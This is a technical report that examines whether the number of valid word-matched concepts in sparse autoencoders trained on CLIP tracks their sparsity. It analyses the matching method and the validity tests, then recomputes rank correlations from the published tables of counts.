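# Does the number of valid concepts in a sparse autoencoder track its sparsity?

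## What the claim says, and how sparse autoencoders work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. It converts a vector of activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Each position in the list is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent will be active for one recognisable thing, such as snow or handwriting, whereas a single unit of the larger network often responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

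Checking whether a given SAE does this is slow, because someone has to look at the inputs that activate each of its latents, usually thousands of them, and decide what, if anything, those inputs have in common. Researchers would therefore like a measure that can be computed automatically. One candidate is a concept count: match the latents to words from a vocabulary, discard matches that are too weak or not unique, and count the rest as valid concepts. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) made such counts for SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and found more valid concepts in the sparser SAEs. If that pattern is reliable, either sparsity or the concept count might replace much of the human inspection, since sparsity takes almost no computation to measure and a concept count takes only a little more.

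### CLIP and superposition

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts the two encoders so that the vector for an image points in nearly the same direction as the vector for its own caption, and away from the vectors for other captions. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity,

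$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. After training, a photograph of a lighthouse and the word "lighthouse" have vectors in one space, and anyone can compare them. This is what makes an automatic concept count possible for CLIP: a latent also corresponds to a direction in the space, and the nearest word is a candidate name for it.

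However, images and text share the embedding space only loosely. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on vision-language models and found a small, stable dictionary of single-modality concepts, with "bridges" linking image concepts to text concepts. For example, the direction that stands for lighthouses in pictures may differ from the vector for the word "lighthouse".

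A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, and a monosemantic unit responds to a single concept. The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts then cannot each have their own axis, so their directions overlap.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can work. Three arrows of length 1 point out from the origin, 120 degrees apart, and represent concepts A, B and C. Each axis is a unit that responds to more than one concept, so both units are polysemantic. If only A is present, projecting the vector onto the three arrows gives 1, −½ and −½, and discarding the negative values leaves only A. If A and B are both present, the projections are ½, ½ and −1, which still identifies the right pair, but at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows sum to zero and none of the concepts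 can be detected.

So superposition works as long as few concepts occur together. That is plausible for photographs, since there are a vast number of kinds of object and any one picture shows only a handful. An SAE relies on the same assumption. If each input contains only a few concepts, it makes sense to look for them in a code with only a few active latents. But nobody knows how few concepts an input contains, and an SAE can have fewer active latents than its input has concepts.

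### The autoencoder and its losses

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries, and let the SAE have $d$ latents. The number $d$ is its width, and $d/n$ is its expansion rate. A common form of the encoder and decoder is

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The vector $z$ holds the values of the latents, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, and the latent adds $z_j$ times this direction to the reconstruction. Training reduces the reconstruction loss $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, averaged over many inputs.

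Once an SAE is wide enough, accurate reconstruction doesn't show that its latents are meaningful. Suppose the SAE gives each entry of $x$ two latents, one for its value when positive and one for its size when negative. These $2n$ latents reconstruct every input perfectly but are exactly as hard to interpret as the original activations. Training therefore has to make the latents more selective than copies of the entries, and SAE designs differ mainly in how training does this.

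The oldest method adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents, to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|z_j|.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also distorts the latents that stay active. Suppose a single latent has a decoder direction of length 1, and the value $a$ would give the best reconstruction. Training minimises $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$, and setting the derivative to zero gives $z=a-\lambda/2$. The latent is therefore too small by $\lambda/2$ however strongly its concept is present, and it drops to zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) notes that methods with an added sparsity term perform well only with a carefully chosen coefficient. In the comparison on CLIP, the SAEs with an L1 penalty are called ReLU.

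A TopK SAE drops the penalty and limits the number of active latents directly. It keeps the $k$ largest values that the encoder produces and sets the rest to zero:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2.$$

The Kempner Institute summary of the work by Papadimitriou and colleagues expresses the same idea as a constraint, minimising the reconstruction error subject to $\|z\|_0\le k$, where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries. This no longer shrinks the values that remain non-zero. The drawback is that the limit on latents is the same for a picture of a blank wall as for a picture of a crowded street.

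Zaigrajew and colleagues present their own design, the Matryoshka SAE, as a way round both problems, which they describe as activation suppression in the one case and rigid constraints in the other. It encodes the input once and then applies TopK several times, with increasing limits $k_1<k_2<\dots<k_h$. Each truncated code goes through the same decoder and yields its own reconstruction $\hat{x}_{k_i}$. The loss is a weighted sum of all the errors:

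$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\alpha_i\,\|x-\hat{x}_{k_i}\|^2.$$

The few largest latents must produce a rough reconstruction alone, and the smaller ones add detail as the limit rises. A single SAE is therefore trained to work at both very sparse and fairly dense settings.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), presented at the same conference, uses the same name for a different design. Its SAE has nested dictionaries, in which a small fixed set of latents has to reconstruct the input by itself, then a larger set that contains it, and so on. The CLIP version has no fixed inner set, and any latent can have one of the largest activations for some input. Results for one design don't necessarily apply to the other.

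### Two meanings of L0

Papers usually report sparsity as L0, but they use that label for two quantities that move in opposite directions. Most use it for the mean number of active latents per input, so a lower L0 means greater sparsity. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) follows this convention and counts the SAE features that activate for a given token (roughly one image patch). The counts are higher for patches near the centre of the image than for those at the edge, so an average L0 can hide a lot of variation.

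Zaigrajew and colleagues instead use L0 for the mean share of latents that are zero, so that higher means sparser. The zero fraction and the number of active latents are related by

$$\text{zero fraction}=1-\frac{\text{active latents}}{\text{width}}.$$

One of their TopK SAEs has a width of 6,144 and a zero fraction of 0.950, so about 307 latents (0.050 × 6,144) are active per input.

That figure doesn't match the SAE's training setting of $k=64$ because Zaigrajew and colleagues remove the TopK step after training. Every latent with a positive value then stays on, including the many that TopK would have cut, so the code is nearly five times as dense as it was in training. Anyone who plots concept counts against sparsity has to choose between the zero fraction, which describes the SAE as it runs after training, and $k$, which describes the pressure that shaped its latents. An argument that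 sparsity makes latents specialise concerns the pressure during training, and therefore $k$.

The choice of convention also makes results easy to misquote, because a positive correlation between concept counts and the zero fraction becomes negative if L0 means the number of active latents. The zero fraction also depends on the SAE's width, unlike the number of active latents. If an SAE doubles in width and the same number of latents stay active for each input, its zero fraction rises.

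A high zero fraction can be less impressive than it looks. Zaigrajew and colleagues report in their abstract that the Matryoshka SAE reaches a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original activations at 80% sparsity. CLIP's larger standard model produces vectors of 768 numbers, so a width of 6,144 is an expansion rate of 8. At that rate, the copying code described above has one active latent per entry of $x$, or one in eight of the total, and the latents it doesn't need are always zero. Its zero fraction is 87.5% and its reconstruction is perfect, but nobody would call its latents concepts. This isn't evidence that the Matryoshka latents are meaningless too, but a zero fraction of 80% with good reconstruction doesn't show that they are meaningful.

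### The claim and its three readings

The claim comes from an appendix, where Zaigrajew and colleagues write that TopK SAEs yield "3–8 times more interpretable concept neurons" than ReLU SAEs, which are denser, with the Matryoshka SAEs in between. "Neurons" here means latents, and the claim is that more of them pass the tests, not that each latent is easier to interpret. They take this as support for the view that sparsity makes latents specialise. Their evidence is a table of counts with no correlation coefficient, so readers have to work out the strength of the relation from the table.

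The claim that the number of valid concepts tracks sparsity was never the main point of *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. The abstract leads with the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Both the abstract and the plain-language summary on the ICML website mention that the method extracted over 120 concepts from CLIP, but neither links the number of concepts to sparsity.

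Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They scored the monosemanticity of individual latents in SAEs for CLIP and similar models, and named sparsity and width as the most influential factors. This agrees with the appendix in direction, but a latent's monosemanticity score is a different quantity from the number of latents that match a word. The scores can rise while that number stays flat, for instance if the latents become very consistent about visual patterns that have no common name. The zero fraction also combines sparsity and width, which they name as separate factors.

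"Concept counts track sparsity" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest version of the claim is that, among a given set of SAEs, the sparser ones tend to have higher counts of valid concepts. A table of counts and zero fractions can settle this for the SAEs it contains. This association is compatible with any explanation, including one in which sparsity has no effect on the count.

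A stronger, causal reading is that making an SAE sparser raises the number of valid concepts. Comparing TopK with ReLU SAEs is not a clean test of this, because they differ in training loss as well as sparsity. The L1 penalty shrinks every active latent and TopK does not, which could affect the directions the decoder learns. A cleaner experiment would fix the design, width and data, vary only $\lambda$ or only $k$, and repeat each run from several random starts. Even then, the range of measured sparsity may be narrow. Zaigrajew and colleagues report a zero fraction of 0.950 for the TopK SAE with $k=64$ and 0.960 for the one with $k=32$, so halving $k$ hardly changed the measured sparsity. The effect, if real, may also have a limit, since Bussmann and colleagues argue that as dictionaries grow, the pressure for sparsity encourages general features to split into narrower ones or be absorbed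 into them.

The most ambitious reading treats sparsity as a measure of interpretability, something a researcher could use to choose between SAEs without examining their latents. This cannot hold without limits. An SAE whose latents are always zero has a perfect zero fraction and represents nothing. Within a sensible range the idea is less absurd, but it depends on two links, from sparsity to the concept count and from the count to what people would judge interpretable, and good correlations on both do not guarantee one between the ends. If each link has a correlation of 0.7, the correlation between sparsity and human judgement can be anything from about −0.02 up to 1, since its lower bound is

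$$0.7\times 0.7-\sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.7^2)}=0.49-0.51.$$

Researchers therefore have to check the score directly against human judgments. Pach and colleagues did this for their monosemanticity score with a large user study before using the score to compare SAEs.

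## How latents are named and valid concepts counted

Counting valid concepts takes little compute, but it requires deciding in advance what counts as a match. Zaigrajew and colleagues had to choose a vocabulary, a treatment of the SAE's bias and a set of tests, and they could have made most of these choices differently. With the same cut-off, the treatment of the bias determines whether the count is in the hundreds or close to zero.

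### Choosing the words

The vocabulary originated in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* by Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024). SpLiCE represents CLIP's vector for an image as a weighted sum of a few word vectors, without using an SAE, so its word list had to cover nearly anything a picture might show. Bhalla and colleagues took the most frequent words and two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images with text. They pruned the list until no two entries had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and kept 10,000 single words and 5,000 phrases.

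Zaigrajew and colleagues use only single words because they think vocabulary concepts should be simple. A latent for birthday parties therefore has to match "birthday" or "party", and if it matches both about equally well, one of the later tests will reject it. The captions also add many entries that aren't standard words, such as "incredibleindia", "runnin" and the fragments "hl" and "hri". A list of common English words would presumably leave these out.

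*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) used one such list, the 20,000 most frequent English words. The model card for the released CLIP SAEs, *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (MSAE) for CLIP*, also lists a file of 20,000 concept names, not the LAION words. Concept counts made with the released files should therefore differ from the published ones, even for the same SAE.

### Matching words to decoder directions

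Let $p_j$ be the decoder direction of latent $j$, scaled to length 1, and let $t_v$ be CLIP's text vector for the word $v$. The name of the latent is the word from the vocabulary $V$ with the highest cosine similarity:

$$s_j=\arg\max_{v\in V}\ \cos(p_j,t_v).$$

The method comes from *Discover-then-Name*, where Rao and colleagues used it to build image classifiers whose inputs are named concepts. (Their formula has arg min, but they write "closest" in the text, so the arg min must be a slip.) Their SAE has no bias, so when only one latent is active, the reconstruction is a multiple of that latent's decoder direction. Finding the word nearest to that direction is therefore like finding the caption CLIP would choose for a picture that contains only that concept.

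The argument depends on CLIP's vectors adding up, so that a picture of two things has roughly the sum of their vectors. Bhalla and colleagues checked this by pasting one image into the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another into the bottom right, then fitting the combined picture's vector as a weighted sum of the two separate vectors. For ImageNet photographs, the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, and the fitted vector had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the real one. The weighted sum therefore approximates the real vector but leaves a fair amount of it unexplained.

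A second difficulty is that CLIP aligns images and text only loosely. Bhalla and colleagues found that similarities between two images, or between two captions, concentrate at positive values, while similarities between an image and a caption concentrate near zero. They correct for this by subtracting the average image vector from the image vectors and the average word vector from the word vectors. Zaigrajew and colleagues also centre each modality. After centring, a word's vector describes how that word differs from the average word, and an image's vector describes how that image differs from the average image.

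Rao and colleagues ran a user study to test whether a high similarity between a latent and its assigned word means that the name is right. They sorted latents by this similarity and sampled some from the top, middle and bottom. Participants saw the images that most activated each latent and judged whether the images had something in common and, if so, whether the name described it. Participants saw less in common among the images when the similarity was lower, which suggests that similarity is informative about interpretability. Names were also less accurate at lower similarity, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that a larger vocabulary would help. A low similarity can therefore mean either that the latent has no clear meaning or that the vocabulary lacks the right word for it.

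### Keeping or removing the bias

The SAEs of Zaigrajew and colleagues do have a bias, $b_{\text{pre}}$. If only latent $j$ is active, with value $z$, the reconstruction is $b_{\text{pre}}+z\,p_j$. The reasoning in *Discover-then-Name* then implies that $p_j$ should resemble $t_v-b_{\text{pre}}$, the word's vector minus the bias. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe subtracting the bias as the standard procedure, but they reject it after trying it.

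With the bias removed from each word's vector, the best similarity for each word clusters around 0.1, with maxima around 0.15 to 0.2. With the vector left unchanged, good matches score above 0.42. If the bias were removed, a cut-off of 0.42 would pass almost no latents from any SAE, and there would be no pattern of counts to explain. Anyone who removed the bias would use a lower cut-off, something like 0.15, but that might pass a different set of latents than 0.42 does with the bias kept.

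They give three empirical reasons for keeping the bias. Matches that scored above 0.42 looked correct. When they inspected latents by hand, they judged that scores around 0.2 without the bias understated matches that scored around 0.5 with it. More than 95% of words also had the same best latent either way. This agreement is reassuring about how the matches are ranked, but the cut-off depends on the size of their scores.

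The reason for the drop is easier to see with the two similarities side by side:

$$\cos(p,t)=\frac{p\cdot t}{\|t\|},\qquad \cos(p,t-b)=\frac{p\cdot t-p\cdot b}{\|t-b\|}.$$

Suppose the word's vector $t$ has length 1, its similarity to the latent is 0.5, and the bias $b$ is at right angles to both. If the bias has length 2, then $t-b$ has length $\sqrt5$ and the similarity falls to $0.5/\sqrt5\approx0.22$, about the size of the drop that Zaigrajew and colleagues describe. If the bias has length 1, the similarity only falls to 0.35. Subtracting the bias would therefore penalise SAEs with long biases, even when the angle between the latent and the word is the same.

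In that respect keeping the bias is the fairer choice, and a better argument for it than the paper's is that decoder directions and centred word vectors are both differences, so it makes sense to compare them. A decoder direction is the change a latent makes to the reconstruction, and a centred word vector is the difference between one word and the average word. The bias is what the SAE outputs when every latent is off, which doesn't correspond to any ordinary image.

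Keeping the bias doesn't make the cut-off equally strict for every SAE, though. Because the inputs are centred, their average is zero. If the reconstructions are right on average, the bias has to cancel the average contribution of the latents:

$$b_{\text{pre}}=-\sum_j \bar z_j\,p_j,$$

where $\bar z_j$ is the mean value of latent $j$. The decoder directions can then share a common component, since the bias takes it out again, and a direction of length 1 has less room for whatever makes the latent distinctive. Say that every decoder direction in some SAE has a component of 0.8 along one shared direction. The distinctive part has length 0.6, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. If that part has a similarity of 0.65 to a word, and the word is at right angles to the shared direction, the latent's score is $0.6\times0.65=0.39$ and it fails. An equally distinctive latent in an SAE with no shared component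 scores 0.65 and passes.

These numbers are made up, and the real effect may be small. But the bias depends on how many latents are active and how strongly, which also differs between sparse and dense SAEs, so the strictness of the test could vary with sparsity. Zaigrajew and colleagues publish similarity histograms only for the Matryoshka SAEs, so we can't tell from them whether 0.42 separates good names from bad ones equally well in the ReLU and TopK SAEs. The starting value of the bias in training also differs between versions of the paper, from the geometric median of the data in the preprint to zero in the conference version.

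### The three tests

A latent always has a nearest word, even if the word is a terrible description of it. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore apply three tests:

1. The similarity between latent and word must exceed 0.42.
2. The highest similarity must be more than twice the second highest.
3. Each latent keeps only one word, the one with the highest similarity.

A similarity of 0.42 corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees, well below the nearly 90 degrees that usually separates two unrelated directions in a space with 768 dimensions. The section on inflated counts discusses how many matches would pass by chance. The exact threshold is a judgement call, and Zaigrajew and colleagues don't always stick to it. When they study how a classifier built on CLIP predicts gender, one of their main examples is a latent named "bearded" with a similarity of 0.38, which is too low to count as a valid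 concept by their own test. They present the celebrity photographs that most activate it as evidence that the name fits.

Latent 3552 passes under the name "smile". It comes from the Matryoshka SAE of width 6,144 whose loss gives the most weight to its sparsest reconstruction. Its similarity to that word is 0.59, well above 0.42. The captions that activate it most include "person with a lovely smile" and "portrait of a senior man smiling", so the name seems right.

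For "smile" to pass the ratio test, the runner-up has to score below $0.59/2=0.295$. Zaigrajew and colleagues don't give the runner-up for this latent, so the following values are invented. If the second-best word were "teeth" at 0.27, the ratio would be $0.59/0.27\approx2.2$, so "smile" would pass and the third test would only discard the weaker word, "teeth". If the second-best word were "smiling" at 0.53, the ratio would be about 1.1 and the latent would fail, even though it would be the same latent and just as easy to understand.

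They show a real failure in latent 17006 of a wider SAE, whose best words are "hl" at 0.45, "hri" at 0.44 and "hig" at 0.43. The ratio is barely above 1. The captions that activate the latent mention a hard rock artist, a hawk, a habitat, a harbour and a hen. The latent seems to respond to words that begin with h, which is a concept of sorts, but the vocabulary has no single word for it.

Synonyms cause the same trouble for more ordinary concepts. A perfect latent for blue would have a decoder direction identical to the vector for "blue". Its similarity to "blue" would be 1, and its similarity to any other word would equal that word's similarity to "blue". Even this latent fails if the vocabulary contains one other word with a similarity of 0.5 or more to "blue". Zaigrajew and colleagues say that the vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu". The pruning in SpLiCE would not prevent this,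 since it removes only pairs with a similarity above 0.9. The test therefore puts concepts that people have many words for at a disadvantage.

They also mention that many of the words, such as the fragments above, have no clear meaning, and that a broad word can match several narrow latents without being a good name for any of them. For example, "mammal" might match one latent for cats and another for dogs.

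The third test exists because of variants such as "bird" and "birdie", and it stops one latent from counting twice. Zaigrajew and colleagues also say it "enforces monosemanticity", but that is too strong, because removing the name "bridge" from a latent that responds to both smiles and bridges doesn't change what it responds to.

After the automatic tests, the researchers check each latent's top words by hand to see whether they are consistent and whether they point to a broader category. For example, several dog breeds among the top words suggest a latent for dogs. Only in this step could someone notice a match that passes the tests but is still wrong. The table of counts has columns for the automatic tests but none for this check, so the manual work doesn't seem to have changed the published numbers.

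### Which way the ratio test runs

The second test has an important ambiguity. "Second highest" could mean the second-best word for a given latent, which is how the appendix reads and how I worked the "smile" example above. It could also mean the second-best latent for a given word. Zaigrajew and colleagues give one example of a rejected match for each reading. For latent 17006 they list its best words, but for the word "6" they list the similarities of its two best latents, 0.40 and 0.17.

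The published counts fit the second meaning better, in which the test compares latents. In the SAE that contains the "smile" latent, 1,429 matches pass the ratio test when that test is applied on its own. If the test compares words, nearly a quarter of the 6,144 latents have a best word that is more than twice as similar as every other word in a long list full of variants, which is hard to believe. If it compares latents, 1,429 words have one latent that clearly stands out, which is much more plausible. The effect of width also supports this reading. For the ReLU SAE with the weakest penalty, the number of matches that pass falls from 169 to 47 to 3 as the width grows from 6,144 to 24,576. Adding latents gives each word more possible matches, so close rivals become more common. If the test compared words, it's not obvious why the count would fall, since the vocabulary stays the same.

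This evidence is indirect, and the code that produced the counts would be a better guide. The two versions test different things. If a latent points exactly halfway between "smile" and "bridge", and the two words are at right angles, its similarity to each is 0.71. A comparison of words gives a ratio of 1 and rejects the latent, as a test for monosemantic latents should. A comparison of latents passes it if at least one of the two words has no other latent close to it. Synonyms don't affect the comparison of latents, but it rejects "smile" if the SAE has two good latents for smiles, perhaps one for children and one for adults, so it penalises an SAE for splitting a concept into finer ones.

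### Words or latents?

The unit of the count is similarly unclear. Zaigrajew and colleagues write that "from 37,445 neurons at expansion rate 8", only 10% passed the similarity tests for TopK SAEs and 1–3% for ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. But an SAE at that expansion rate has only 6,144 latents. The larger figure can't be a total over several such SAEs either, because it isn't a multiple of 6,144.

The percentages are most likely shares of the 37,445 words in the vocabulary rather than of the 6,144 latents. The TopK SAE with $k=32$ has 4,081 matches above 0.42, which is 10.9% of 37,445 but 66% of 6,144. The Matryoshka SAE with the "smile" latent has 1,136, which is 3.0% of 37,445 but 18% of 6,144. Not every SAE fits the stated ranges with 37,445 as the base (the ReLU SAE with the strongest penalty comes out at 8.8%), but the percentages make no sense with 6,144. So the first column of the table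 appears to count words that have at least one good latent, rather than counting latents.

The released files don't settle the matter because they come with the other vocabulary. But in the model card *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (MSAE) for CLIP*, the name of a score file includes the number of words, 20,000 in that case, next to the length of the vectors. If 37,445 is the equivalent number for the LAION words, that list is far longer than SpLiCE's final list of 10,000 single words. Zaigrajew and colleagues would then have used a longer list from the same captions, possibly one not pruned for near-duplicates, which would explain the debris.

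The counts for the SAE with the "smile" latent show how much each condition removes. The units in the last column are inferred.

| Condition | Matches | What it probably counts |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.42 | 1,136 | Words |
| Best match | 1,628 | Latents that are the best match for some word |
| Above 0.42 and best match | 237 | Pairs of one word and one latent |
| Ratio above 2 | 1,429 | Words |
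| All conditions | 140 | Pairs of one word and one latent |

On this reading, 1,136 words share 237 latents, or nearly five words per latent, about what one would expect from a vocabulary with many variants of the same word. The ratio test then removes 97 of the 237 pairs.

The choice between counting words and counting latents matters less for the last row, which is the basis for the claim about sparsity. If the matching first finds the best latent for each word and then keeps only the best word for each latent, the pairs are one to one and both counts are the same. If it starts by finding the best word for each latent, two latents can share a word and the counts can differ. Either way, 140 valid concepts is 2.3% of the SAE's latents, or 0.4% of the words, so the concept count describes only a small part of what the SAE has learned. The other 97.7% of latents may be meaningless or may lack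 a distinctive one-word name.

At least one entry in the table is wrong. For the TopK SAE with $k=64$ at the largest width, the table lists 167 best matches but 1,238 best matches above 0.42. The second group is part of the first, so it can't be larger. The neighbouring SAEs have between 3,300 and 3,900 best matches, which suggests a copying error. The final counts show no such contradiction.

### Naming latents by what activates them

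Matching decoder directions to words is fast because it needs no images, and one matrix multiplication compares every word with every latent. But a decoder direction only shows what a latent adds to the reconstruction. The encoder determines when the latent is active, and the two may not match. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained SAEs from different random starts and measured how well the learned directions matched between runs. For the TopK SAE with $k=64$, the score was 0.688 for decoder directions and only 0.240 for encoder directions. A latent can therefore have a clear and reproducible name based on its decoder direction, while the inputs that activate it are less reproducible.

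The older alternative starts from those inputs. CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng published in 2023, runs a large set of images through the network and records how strongly each unit responds to each image. CLIP separately scores every image against every word. CLIP-Dissect then names each unit with the word whose scores rise and fall with the unit's responses. The method works for networks other than CLIP because it needs only the unit's responses, not a direction in CLIP's space. But the name depends on the images. If none of them show a lighthouse, CLIP-Dissect can't find that concept, whereas a decoder direction can still match the word "lighthouse".

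In their user study, Rao and colleagues compared the SAE's latents with a baseline of CLIP's own units, named by CLIP-Dissect, and found the latents significantly easier to interpret. The two groups differed in both the kind of unit and the naming method. The result is good evidence that SAE latents respond more consistently than CLIP's own units, but little evidence of which method gives better names to the same latent.

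A language model that can read images could also name a latent by describing what the images that most activate it have in common. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that this is common practice but chose the matching method because it takes less computation. The names it gives are less precise. One of their valid latents is named "alcoholic", with a similarity of 0.52, and its top captions are about pouring beer, full beer bottles and customers drinking at a bar. A person or a language model would more likely write "beer" or "alcoholic drinks". A written description could also cover latent 17006, whose words begin with h, and would not depend on whether the vocabulary contains "blau".

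Descriptions can also be wrong because the images that most activate a latent usually have several things in common, and the language model may pick the wrong one. The top images for a "smile" latent could easily all be portraits, so the model might describe it as "portraits" even though it doesn't activate on portraits of people who look serious. Language models also tend to find a theme in a set of images that has none. Counting concepts this way would therefore still require a test of validity, such as whether the description predicts which new images activate the latent.

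## Testing the correlation on the published counts

Zaigrajew and colleagues list concept counts in their appendix for 27 SAEs, covering nine kinds at three widths each. Other tables list each SAE's zero fraction. The correlation coefficients below are this report's own calculations from those tables, not results from the paper.

### The experiment

All 27 SAEs work on image vectors from CLIP ViT-L/14, the larger of the two CLIP models in the paper. They were trained on images from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. There were 2,905,936 training images, according to file names in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (MSAE) for CLIP*. Expansion rates of 8, 16 and 32 give widths of 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576. The zero fractions are averages over ImageNet-1k, a separate collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

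Three of the nine kinds are ReLU SAEs with different penalties λ, four are TopK SAEs with different limits k, and two are Matryoshka SAEs. One Matryoshka SAE weights all its reconstructions equally (UW, for uniform weighting), and the other gives the most weight to the sparsest (RW, for reverse weighting).

| SAE | Zero fraction, rate 8 | Rate 16 | Rate 32 | Concept count, rate 8 | Rate 16 | Rate 32 |
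|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 32 | 0.960 | 0.972 | 0.938 | 216 | 197 | 203 |
| TopK, k = 64 | 0.950 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 238 | 232 | 238 |
| TopK, k = 128 | 0.928 | 0.960 | 0.964 | 211 | 226 | 231 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.03 | 0.920 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 97 | 31 | 16 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 0.900 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 134 | 126 | 127 |
| Matryoshka RW | 0.829 | 0.884 | 0.927 | 140 | 132 | 121 |
| Matryoshka UW | 0.748 | 0.830 | 0.908 | 125 | 128 | 98 |
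| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 0.649 | 0.716 | 0.781 | 29 | 19 | 7 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.001 | 0.553 | 0.664 | 0.653 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The concept counts include only concepts that pass all the tests. One of the zero fractions is doubtful. For the TopK SAE with k = 64, every measurement at rate 32 is identical to the one at rate 16, except the number of latents that were never active in training. Two separately trained SAEs would not match to three digits on every other measurement, so one row is almost certainly a copy of the other, and the paper doesn't show which is right.

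### The rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. Rank the SAEs from sparsest to densest, rank them again from most concepts to fewest, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of SAE $i$. With $n$ SAEs and no ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's ρ is 1 if ranking the SAEs by valid-concept count gives the same order as ranking them by zero fraction, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. Tied SAEs share their average rank, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Ranks suit this problem because nobody has proposed that the count rises linearly with the zero fraction. At a fixed width, ranking by the number of active latents instead of the zero fraction only flips the sign of ρ.

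At rate 8 the two orderings are close. The TopK SAEs with k = 32 and k = 64 swap places, which adds 1 + 1 to the sum. Matryoshka RW is sixth in sparsity but fourth in concepts, which adds 4, and Matryoshka UW is one place out, which adds 1. The worst mismatch is the ReLU SAE with λ = 0.03, which is fourth in sparsity but only seventh in concepts, and it adds 9. The total is 16, so

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 16}{9\times 80}\approx 0.87.$$

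The same calculation gives 0.83 at rate 16 and 0.78 at rate 32. Leaving out the SAE with the doubtful zero fraction lowers them to 0.76 and 0.68. So the association in this table is fairly strong at every width.

Randomly shuffling the nine counts would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.87 less than 1% of the time. However, this comparison treats the nine SAEs as independent, and they aren't. Four of them share the TopK recipe, and three of those four have the three highest counts at every width. Two of the ReLU SAEs always have the two lowest. Any difference between TopK and ReLU other than sparsity could therefore produce much of the same correlation.

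A fairer check compares SAEs only with others of the same design. The four TopK SAEs make six pairs, the three ReLU SAEs make three, and the two Matryoshka SAEs make one. At rate 8, the sparser SAE has the higher count in nine of these ten pairs. Of the 24 × 6 × 2 = 288 ways to shuffle the counts within designs, only seven (about 2.4%) give at least nine such pairs. The result is also nine out of ten at the other two widths, although the doubtful zero fraction affects at least one of them. Each count comes from a single training run, so this is modest evidence that the association isn't purely a difference between designs.

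### Which test produces the correlation

The paper also lists how many matches meet each condition alone, so it's possible to see which of them follows sparsity. At rate 8 the correlations with the zero fraction are:

| Condition | ρ at rate 8 |
|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.42 | 0.97 |
| Best match | 0.17 |
| Above 0.42 and best match | 0.83 |
| Ratio above 2 | 0.37 |
| All conditions | 0.87 |

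Sparsity correlates almost perfectly with the count that passes the similarity test, but hardly at all with the count of best matches. This is because the densest of the nine SAEs, the ReLU SAE with λ = 0.001, has the most best matches (4,116), though only 77 of them have a similarity above 0.42.

On the ratio test, the TopK SAEs have more matches as they become less sparse, from 999 at k = 32 to 1,322, 1,508 and 1,579 as k rises to 256. The modest positive correlation of 0.37 with sparsity comes from the difference between designs, since all three ReLU SAEs have fewer than 400 matches.

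Among the TopK SAEs, greater sparsity brings more strong matches (pairs that are above 0.42 and also best matches), but a smaller share of them pass the ratio test. This suggests that the correlation between sparsity and concepts is not simply a matter of latents becoming more specialised, since one would then expect results on the tests of strength and uniqueness to improve together.

| SAE, rate 8 | Strong matches | Share that also pass the ratio test | Concept count |
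|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 32 | 1,021 | 21% | 216 |
| TopK, k = 64 | 873 | 27% | 238 |
| TopK, k = 128 | 455 | 46% | 211 |
| TopK, k = 256 | 168 | 80% | 134 |
| Matryoshka RW | 237 | 59% | 140 |
| Matryoshka UW | 195 | 64% | 125 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.03 | 874 | 11% | 97 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.003 | 217 | 13% | 29 |
| ReLU, λ = 0.001 | 77 | 10% | 8 |

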